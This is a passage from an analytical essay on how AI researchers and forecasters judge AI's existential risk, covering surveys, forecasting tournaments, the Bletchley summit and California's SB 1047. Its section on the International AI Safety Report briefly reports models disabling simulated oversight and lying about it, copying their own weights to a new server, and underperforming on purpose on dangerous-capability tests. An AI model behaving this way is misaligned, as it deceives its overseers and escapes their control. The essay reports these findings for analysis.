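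Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they saw risks and benefits together. The largest group, 40.9 percent, saw both as high. Only 20.6 percent were simply positive and 9.5 percent were sceptical, according to the summary by O'Donovan and colleagues. A scientist in the largest group could easily say in the UCL survey that risks and benefits balance and in the AI Impacts survey that extinction is a real possibility.

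UCL overstated its result when it answered, "Our survey suggests not." The team showed that existential risk is not most researchers' top worry, but it did not ask the other 97 percent whether the subject concerned them at all. Oren Etzioni had made a similar mistake with his 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows.

The AI Impacts figures have the opposite limit, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance without thinking that it should come before everything else. When Grace and her colleagues asked about particular dangers, their respondents answered much like UCL's. More than half thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of six scenarios, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should get higher priority.

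### The people who did not reply

In each of these surveys, most of the people invited did not respond. This creates a risk of non-response bias, where the people who answer hold different opinions from those who do not. For example, researchers who are concerned about AI might be more likely to respond, and the results would then exaggerate how common concern is.

Suppose that 15 percent of researchers reply to a survey, and that 40 percent of those who reply put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more. If concerned and unconcerned researchers are equally likely to reply, 40 percent is also the right figure for the whole field.

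Now suppose that 24 percent of concerned researchers reply, compared with 12 percent of unconcerned ones. Out of every 100 people invited, 25 are concerned and 6 of them reply, while 75 are unconcerned and 9 of them reply. The survey team would report that 40 percent of researchers are concerned, based on 6 of 15 replies, when the true share is 25 percent. That is a serious error, but a quarter of the field would still be a lot of people.

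The UCL survey could be biased in the opposite direction. If researchers who put existential risk first were half as likely as others to take part, their true share would be about 6 percent instead of 3, which would still not make existential risk the field's main worry.

Grace has several reasons to think that the bias in her survey is small. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks. Her team offered payment and sent many reminders, so that people without strong feelings would also have a reason to reply. Around 95 percent of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. About 15 percent of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

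Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. Only 10.3 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, the answer that a safety specialist would presumably give. AI Impacts looked separately at those who said "a little" or "very little," and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was also 5 percent. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote it.

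This is a strong answer to the claim that worried enthusiasts produced the 5 percent median, but a weaker defence of the mean and of the share of people giving at least 10 percent. Those two figures depend on the more worried respondents, and a moderate surplus of them could raise both without changing the median.

Women replied at about 66 percent of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia replied at 84 percent of the average rate and gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their lower response rate might have made the results slightly less worried.

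Some people may also decline because they dislike surveys of this kind. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* says that academic researchers became wary of predictions after the "AI winters," the periods when the field had a bad name for promising too much. Such researchers might well delete an email about the future of AI. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10 percent of nonrespondents, though she doubts that there are so many.

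### Which sample is better

Grace considers UCL's method worse than her own in most of the ways that matter, and points to its response rate of 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for her survey. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6 percent. UCL invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. The UCL team's rate counts everyone who started, while Grace's counts only those included in the analysis, or 4.3 percent. Grace's figure is the fairer comparison, because answers left out of the analysis can't make the sample more representative.

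Neither rate is unusual. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only around 10 percent. Bao and colleagues got 8 percent. A low rate leaves more room for bias, though it does not prove that a result is biased. UCL did less to guard against bias because it offered no payment.

Grace also complained that UCL had not been transparent about how it chose its survey population. The 2026 paper now largely addresses this by explaining which categories of papers the team searched, over which dates, and how it drew names from the list.

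The two teams also invited different kinds of people. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published peer-reviewed work in top AI venues in the past year. UCL's list was much broader and included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. A biologist who uses AI to sort images of cells may know a great deal about the mistakes it makes at work but have no particular view on superintelligence, so her opinion on everyday harm would be more informative than her forecast of extinction.

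O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL point out that an organization focused on existential risk ran the AI Impacts survey. This is fair, but they had expectations too. They describe their 3 percent figure as a "corrective" to the attention AI safety researchers give to long-term risks, and they say their results show that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. Both teams published their questions, so readers can judge the wording.

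### Is a probability worth asking for?

The respondents who had thought "very little" about the subject present another problem for Grace. Her example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this," so although a passion for AI safety can't explain their figure of 5 percent, they can't have based it on much knowledge.

Five percent may also be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out." Someone who believed the chance was one in 10,000 would have to type 0.01, and few people are used to thinking about such small numbers. Most people also answer in round numbers, so the median can hardly be anything except 1, 2, 5 or 10, and its steadiness since 2016 is less impressive than it first appears.

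Other answers in the same survey also varied greatly with the wording. The team asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked some respondents the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The dates ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, but they were about 70 years apart.

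The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Some people named the year by which an event would have a 50 percent chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen by a certain year. For machines that could do every task, the first method gave a 50 percent chance within 17 years, and the second gave the same chance within 34 years.

Grace and her colleagues reported all this themselves. They ask their questions in several ways to find out how much the wording matters, and they warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Because a small change of wording can double a forecast, readers can conclude little from the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

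Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to putting a number on the risk of extinction at all, because a number sounds scientific even when it has no data behind it. Her example is the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade" was above 10 percent. She is right that nobody can calculate such a figure from records of past extinctions. However, she describes it as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, about six years sooner than he said. The time span is easy to lose when repeating these estimates, and a risk over four years is far more alarming than the same risk over ten.

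Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. The first is that people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. The second is that governments have to guess in any case. A minister who decides to leave AI alone is guessing that the danger is small, even if nobody writes down a percentage. Grace thinks the rough guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge, but she does not call them reliable. She would rather see them lead to more careful study than have anyone act on the exact numbers.

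The survey is more reliable as evidence of researchers' concern than as a forecast. Even with a fair amount of bias and careless rounding, it would still show that many researchers do not dismiss the risk. It is useful as a forecast only if their guesses contain some real information about the future, and so far nobody has shown that they do. Forecasting tournaments, in which people with measured track records answer similar questions, are one attempt to find out.

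The UCL team values researchers' opinions as evidence of what concerns the people who steer the technology, not as predictions. This avoids false precision. But a government can't learn from a list of greatest worries whether the experts rule out a catastrophe, which is one of the main things it would want to know.

The UCL team also argued, in remarks quoted by Tech Brew (2025), that "distance lends enchantment," meaning that the researchers closest to AI are less certain about it than the company heads and self-proclaimed experts who dominate the public debate. That is plausible, and it fits the wide spread of answers to AI Impacts. UCL's survey is a weak test of the claim because the team did not ask company heads the same questions. The outsiders it did use for comparison, members of the British public in an earlier poll, were less enthusiastic about AI than the researchers.

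### Groups that choose themselves

In February 2026, the median estimate of extinction risk among 59 leaders of AI safety organizations and research was 25 percent, five times the figure from AI Impacts' broad sample. These leaders have probably read more of the arguments than almost anyone else. They have also built careers on the belief that the danger is serious, and researchers who found the same arguments weak mostly went to work on something else.

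The gap could exist because studying the subject makes people more worried, or because worried people choose to study it. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. That would require a study that followed researchers from before they encountered the arguments until some time afterwards. Until then, the 25 percent figure is good evidence of what safety leaders believe, but not of what the field as a whole believes.

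### Scaling, slowing and stopping

The AAAI surveyed 475 people for a 2025 panel report, and 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun had said much the same about language models in 2023. If they are right, there is more time to work on safety, but this has no bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous once somebody built it.

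Researchers' views of what AI cannot do have also dated quickly. In 2023, respondents to AI Impacts expected AI to be able to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 22 years, and to solve famous open problems of the kind that carry a million-dollar prize in 27. Both forecasts were much too slow. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, whose author attended a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, says it is now "very hard to find concrete tasks" that researchers would confidently say AI will be unable to do for long. UCL's fieldwork is also old by this standard, since it ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

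Seventy-seven percent of the AAAI's respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation. Neither result is a call to halt AI development. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, respondents disagreed.

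Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. How much this shows about the field depends on who received the survey, how many of them replied and what other answers they could choose. The split between slowing and stopping also matters, because the majority could include both researchers who want every new model to wait for a safety test and researchers who want no new models at all. These two groups would be asking governments for very different things.

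## Why informed people disagree

Surveys show that AI researchers disagree widely about the danger, but they don't explain why. One possible explanation is that the two sides have never spent enough time on each other's arguments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation by paying people to debate one another for months.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before ChatGPT came out. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other possible sources of disaster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Everyone first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group of superforecasters or experts. The organizers then merged the groups so that the two sides had to argue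 with each other and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the people who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters thought, and they are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot. Their higher scores therefore don't show that they are better at predicting the future.

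The results are easy to misquote, because the tournament asked about disasters caused by AI and also about disasters from any cause. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
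| Any cause leads to human extinction | 1% | 6% |

Quoting the 6 percent as the experts' figure for AI doubles their estimate. The experts' answers on AI came from only about 30 AI specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the months of argument did not materially change these forecasts on either side. They suspect that people look for evidence that they are right when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. They note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is weak evidence, because anyone who thinks the danger will come from much more capable machines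 would forecast the same way. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is better evidence that they had been talking mostly to those who agreed with them.

Some reasons for the disagreement were more mundane. In comments under the institute's announcement, participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates they knew only by anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a neutral sample, since about 42 percent had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

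The form of the question may also affect the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000," instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, but even a much smaller effect could considerably change a figure like 0.38 percent.

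When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups still gave AI the largest share.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much closer contact. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, including safety researchers. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side, and the two summarized each other's views. The sceptics also read the case for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

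At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 percent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eight weeks later the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Some of this small change had little to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4.

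The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade.

The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 percent. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond people in every field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

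Much of the disagreement is about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40 percent chance. If the sceptics are right about the date, people have four centuries to make AI safe by finding and fixing faults, which is roughly how Yann LeCun expected it to happen.

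The two groups also started from different historical comparisons. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. It's hard to say which is the better guide to AI, and the participants did not settle the question in eight weeks of discussion.

The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which can be unlikely to hold even when each step is probably right. If an argument has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has only a 33 percent chance. That is still a very high risk of catastrophe. The sceptics' figure of 0.1 percent would require each step to have a chance of only about 25 percent. So general distrust of long arguments does not justify such a low figure unless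 the sceptic also thinks that most of the steps are probably wrong.

The participants and organizers suggested about 250 questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, might bring the two sides together. The best one was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

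The expected change is small partly because people think the answer that would change their minds is unlikely. In one of the study's illustrations, a worried person starts at 25 percent and would drop to about 6 percent if a reassuring event happened, but she gives that event only a one-in-five chance. If it doesn't happen, she goes up to about 30 percent. The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of harmful power-seeking or lethal technology in practice. A theoretical advance that reassured the worried group might therefore mean little to the sceptics.

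### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been answered by events, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

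| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters had expected the olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

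Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI results don't show that the experts were better forecasters overall. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. Individual participants also did no better than two very simple forecasts, that nothing would change and that current trends would continue. The four failures on AI questions are not independent, because they all result from the same rapid progress in language models.

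The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the risk by 2100. Someone who misjudges when AI will win a maths medal can still be right that it won't kill anyone.

The superforecasters' error does matter by their own reasoning, though. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. A superforecaster who now expects AGI much sooner therefore has a reason to be more worried than in 2022. But the experts' estimate was still six times as high under the same assumption, so disagreement about how soon AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap.

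### The expert panel in 2026

Since June 2025 the institute has also run regular surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy specialists, superforecasters and the general public. Its first report on the surveys, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), notes that little earlier work had systematically mapped what such groups believe about AI. In the first three rounds the experts disagreed widely and expressed a lot of uncertainty.

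The institute corrected its description of one widely repeated figure from the panel. It first reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose rapid progress as the best description of events at the end of 2030. That share can differ from the chance of rapid progress, just as a lawyer who expects a quarter of the jury to vote "guilty" may not think there is a 25 percent chance of a conviction. After readers pointed this out, the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose that description.

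In spring 2026 the panel forecast again how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, a question it had also answered in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters had both raised their forecasts, the superforecasters by about twice as much. Both groups thought AGI was 80 percent likely to arrive this century. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, so the superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group about timing.

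Even the new forecasts may be too low. The median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The next round of questions, in May and June, was about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The forecasters' main reason for the difference was that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

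The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62 percent. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, the second of which would be unintended. So people who think extinction very unlikely may still expect serious accidents.

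The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expects rapid progress both to make people live longer and to make a catastrophe more likely, so it doesn't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. The median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI advances rapidly and 85 if it advances slowly.

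### Are the unworried uninformed?

Many people who worry about AI suspect that people who aren't worried have never studied the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those he invited, how well they knew several ideas from safety research and what they thought of the risks. Their opinions fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people could switch off if it misbehaved and another that expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. The least worried experts were the least familiar with the safety ideas.

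Field writes in his summary that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the chess robot that resists being switched off. This doesn't match his detailed results, in which 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, so at least 37 percent knew a little about it. By either figure, most of these experts did not know one of the main arguments for concern.

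Ignorance of the subject might explain why they are calm. But the cause could also run the other way, as with the leaders of AI safety organizations, because people who are already worried have more reason to study it. Most people who reject astrology couldn't explain what the houses of a horoscope are, but few would say that this is why they reject it.

The sample may also overstate the link in the whole field, since about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. These researchers knew the vocabulary from their work, but were slightly less familiar than the other respondents with some ordinary machine-learning concepts.

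Ignorance may well explain why some AI researchers are calm, but it doesn't explain why the 11 sceptics in the 2023 study were. That study is better evidence on this point because its participants spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the other side's case. Their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

### Inside and outside the labs

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI would take over AI research. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), they report that 20 of the 25 named this among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This result doesn't measure opinion across the field, because the team had invited 182 people and found many of them through papers and workshops on closely related subjects, or through personal contacts.

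In interviews for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than staff at the frontier labs. Interviewees offered three explanations for the difference: people who believe in the technology go to work for the companies, lab staff have seen progress exceed expectations firsthand, and companies exaggerate because they need investors.

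Exaggeration for investors can't fully explain the division, because the interviews were anonymous and researchers had little to gain by overselling in private. If closeness to progress explains it, outsiders should become less doubtful as stronger models reach the public, and the superforecasters on the institute's panel have moved in that direction. The division also isn't clean. Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed doubt at some point that improvements would keep leading to further improvements. Only 14 had never worked at a frontier lab, so at least two of the doubters had.

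Interviewees named milestones that would show AI research was being automated, and AI has since reached some of them. Field cites the "AI Scientist" from the Japanese company Sakana, which has written papers that passed peer review for a workshop. He also cites a system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that repeatedly edits training code, trains a model, and keeps or discards the change. Field counts the olympiad gold as well, although AI achieved it shortly before the interviews began.

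Another milestone was an AI training a new model by itself. Vincent Conitzer, who wrote *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recently got an AI to do this as an ordinary user, with a single request. It trained a small language model from scratch and then, when he asked, worked on improving it. The result was far weaker than the AI that had made it. So AI can now carry out many steps of AI research, but these examples don't show that it can design a successor better than itself without human help, which is what the interviewees doubted.

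People who share the worry can also imagine very different futures. Conitzer describes a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would be safe to let AI improve itself. The suggestions included fixing weaknesses in computer security and making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the proposals varied so much because some people imagined a stronger version of today's software, others imagined machines running their own factories, and others imagined minds that people couldn't understand at all.

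### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a different pattern, a "certainty trough." The people who built and tested the guidance systems were quite uncertain about them, because they knew how many assumptions went into each test. The managers and officers who relied on the missiles but didn't do the technical work were the most confident. Outsiders who distrusted the programme or preferred a rival technology, such as bombers, were also highly uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident group in the middle forms the trough.

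The idea fits part of the AI dispute. It would explain why a company head might speak about the future with more confidence than the researchers who run the experiments, as the UCL survey team suspected. It fits the interviews less well, because lab researchers, who are closest to the work, were more confident about explosive growth than academics were. Lab researchers might also belong in the trough, since they are committed to their company's programme. But if the same people can count as builders or as believers depending on the result, the theory doesn't predict much.

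MacKenzie's pattern is also about how sure people are, not whether they are right. The confident officer might have had an accurate missile.

### Who gains from a warning

Listeners often judge a warning by what the speaker stands to gain. Heads of AI companies have the most obvious interest, because a frightening product also sounds powerful and strict rules can keep out smaller rivals. One startup founder among Field's interviewees said that labs need to raise "another $20 billion every year," which is a strong reason to impress investors. But a warning also scares customers and invites regulation, and a lawyer could quote it in court after an accident. Conitzer wonders whether any company would advertise how much damage its product can do.

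Staff who resign usually give up a high salary and access to the newest models, which makes their warnings more credible. But they may also gain a large audience, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic and wrote in a widely shared post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." Some leave with a grievance, and their knowledge of the company's models soon goes out of date.

Academics risk their reputations if they make bold predictions that fail, and AI researchers remember the AI winters. This pushes them towards caution, whether or not caution is correct. But a professor who warns of catastrophe may attract grants and press attention. Campaigners depend on donors who believe the danger is serious, so they would risk losing funding if they concluded that it isn't, although some could earn far more at the companies they criticize.

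Nearly everyone therefore has some reason to exaggerate the risks and some reason to play them down, so a listener who judges by motive alone can dismiss whichever side he already dislikes. A motive doesn't show whether a claim is true, but it is a good reason to get an independent opinion. Motive matters more when nobody else can check the claim, as with a company's statements about a model it hasn't released.

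Self-interest also can't be the main cause of the disagreement. The tournament offered both sides money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments, and the superforecasters had earned their reputations by predicting politics and economics rather than by building or criticizing AI. After four months, they and the AI specialists still disagreed almost as much as they had at the start.

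## 2023 to early 2026: governments act on disputed evidence

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked on German codes. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

The governments that signed, including China and the United States, accepted that substantial risks might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent." They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional," and admitted that nobody fully understood what the most capable models could do. Ten years earlier, most AI researchers had not feared losing control of the systems they built.

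They promised much less. The governments resolved to identify risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them and meet again in 2024. They encouraged companies to offer "context-appropriate transparency." No government committed to test a model, pass a law or stop anything, and each could keep its own approach. The text uses the word "appropriate" nine times. Like the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, it gives no probability, so a government that thought catastrophe very unlikely could agree in good faith.

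On the summit's second day, a smaller group that did not include China endorsed a separate statement on working together on safety testing, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies.

### A report by people who disagree

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific report on the most capable AI systems, and Yoshua Bengio became its chair. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for writing it, several of which help people with opposing views to write one text.

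More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate members of an advisory panel. The panel gives only technical comments and the independent writers decide what to print, whereas governments approve the summary for policymakers in the UN's climate reports line by line. The writers recommend no policies, so contributors who want a halt can work with those who want no new laws without settling that disagreement. Under a disclaimer, the text need not represent any individual contributor's views.

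These rules have attracted a wide range of people. Hinton, Russell and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan are senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the edition's writers, have argued in a book that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful." The printed list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

Where the contributors disagree, the writers describe the disagreement and try to explain it. On loss of control, they report that some experts find it implausible, while others find it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be. They attribute the split to different expectations of what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. This is honest, but "some experts" could mean a dozen people or half the field, and a minister who wants to know which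 would have to look at the surveys.

### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 edition contains the best-known wording of the evidence dilemma, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Policymakers who act early might adopt measures that turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary," but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible," for instance if capabilities advance suddenly.

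In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work or even do harm. This correction is useful because the case for acting early often assumes that a government can easily repeal a bad rule.

The dilemma is hardest with loss of control. Bengio and colleagues think this would require systems that can undermine control, a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and people who deploy the systems where they can do damage.

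In early 2026, the evidence on AI capability was mixed. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs," some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what appeared to be its own code and weights to a new server. But models still lost track of long tasks, and they could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, which a model would have to pass to spread on its own.

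An AI can develop a harmful tendency that nobody intended. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, and nobody could tell this from its behaviour in training because going there also meant collecting the coin.

Deployment is the part that people control most directly. It matters how critical the surrounding system is, what the AI can access and what it is allowed to do. A customer service chatbot has few ways to copy itself, even if its goals are odd.

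Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but well below the level that would enable loss of control. They call the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous." They wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about six times as long, which made the finding that models could not work alone for long less reassuring than it had been in February.

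Their findings also cast doubt on the dilemma's assumption that a government will get better evidence by waiting. Models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested. In some experiments, they scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. If this continues, a government could wait several years and end up with test results it trusts less.

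### What SB 1047 required

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the legislature approved the final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) at the end of August.

Until 2027, the bill would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of those models. It was meant to prevent "critical harm," which included mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Those are mostly cases of misuse. The term also covered harm that could be unintended, where a model acting with little human supervision caused damage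 on the same scale by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

A developer had these main duties:

- Before training, it had to protect the model from theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that explained how it would test for critical harm.
- It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such harm.
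- From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year.
- It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, within 72 hours according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.
- It could not punish employees who reported dangers to the authorities.

The bill combined disclosure with mandatory testing. Its ban on unsafe releases was close to a power to block releases, except that the company would judge its own model first and would not need an agency's permission to release it.

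### The scientists take sides

Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. On 7 August, they and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the governor that it was the "bare minimum for effective regulation" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. Li and Ng both said they wanted some AI regulation, so much of the argument was about what the law should regulate.

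One objection was that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. In *Fortune*, Li (2024) wrote that no developer could predict every use. Ng had made the same complaint about an earlier draft. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs, they would close or make motors too weak to be useful. He wanted governments to regulate the blender and the bomb instead of the motor.

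This is a good argument about misuse, but a weaker one about unintended harm. A motor does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine, while an AI agent can take actions that neither its maker nor its user chose. Ng also overstated what the bill would require, at least in its final form. He wrote that no builder could ensure that a model would never cause $500 million of damage, but that version required only "reasonable care." Replying to Li, Marcus similarly pointed out that developers would not have to predict every use, only take reasonable precautions against a few very serious harms.

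Li also worried about the bill's effect on open-source AI, in which developers publish a model for anyone to download and change. She thought the required "kill switch" would discourage people from building on a program that somebody else could delete. Bengio (2024) replied, also in Fortune, that developers only had to be able to shut down models under their own control. The final text includes this limit, so the requirement would not have applied to a copy on a student's laptop.

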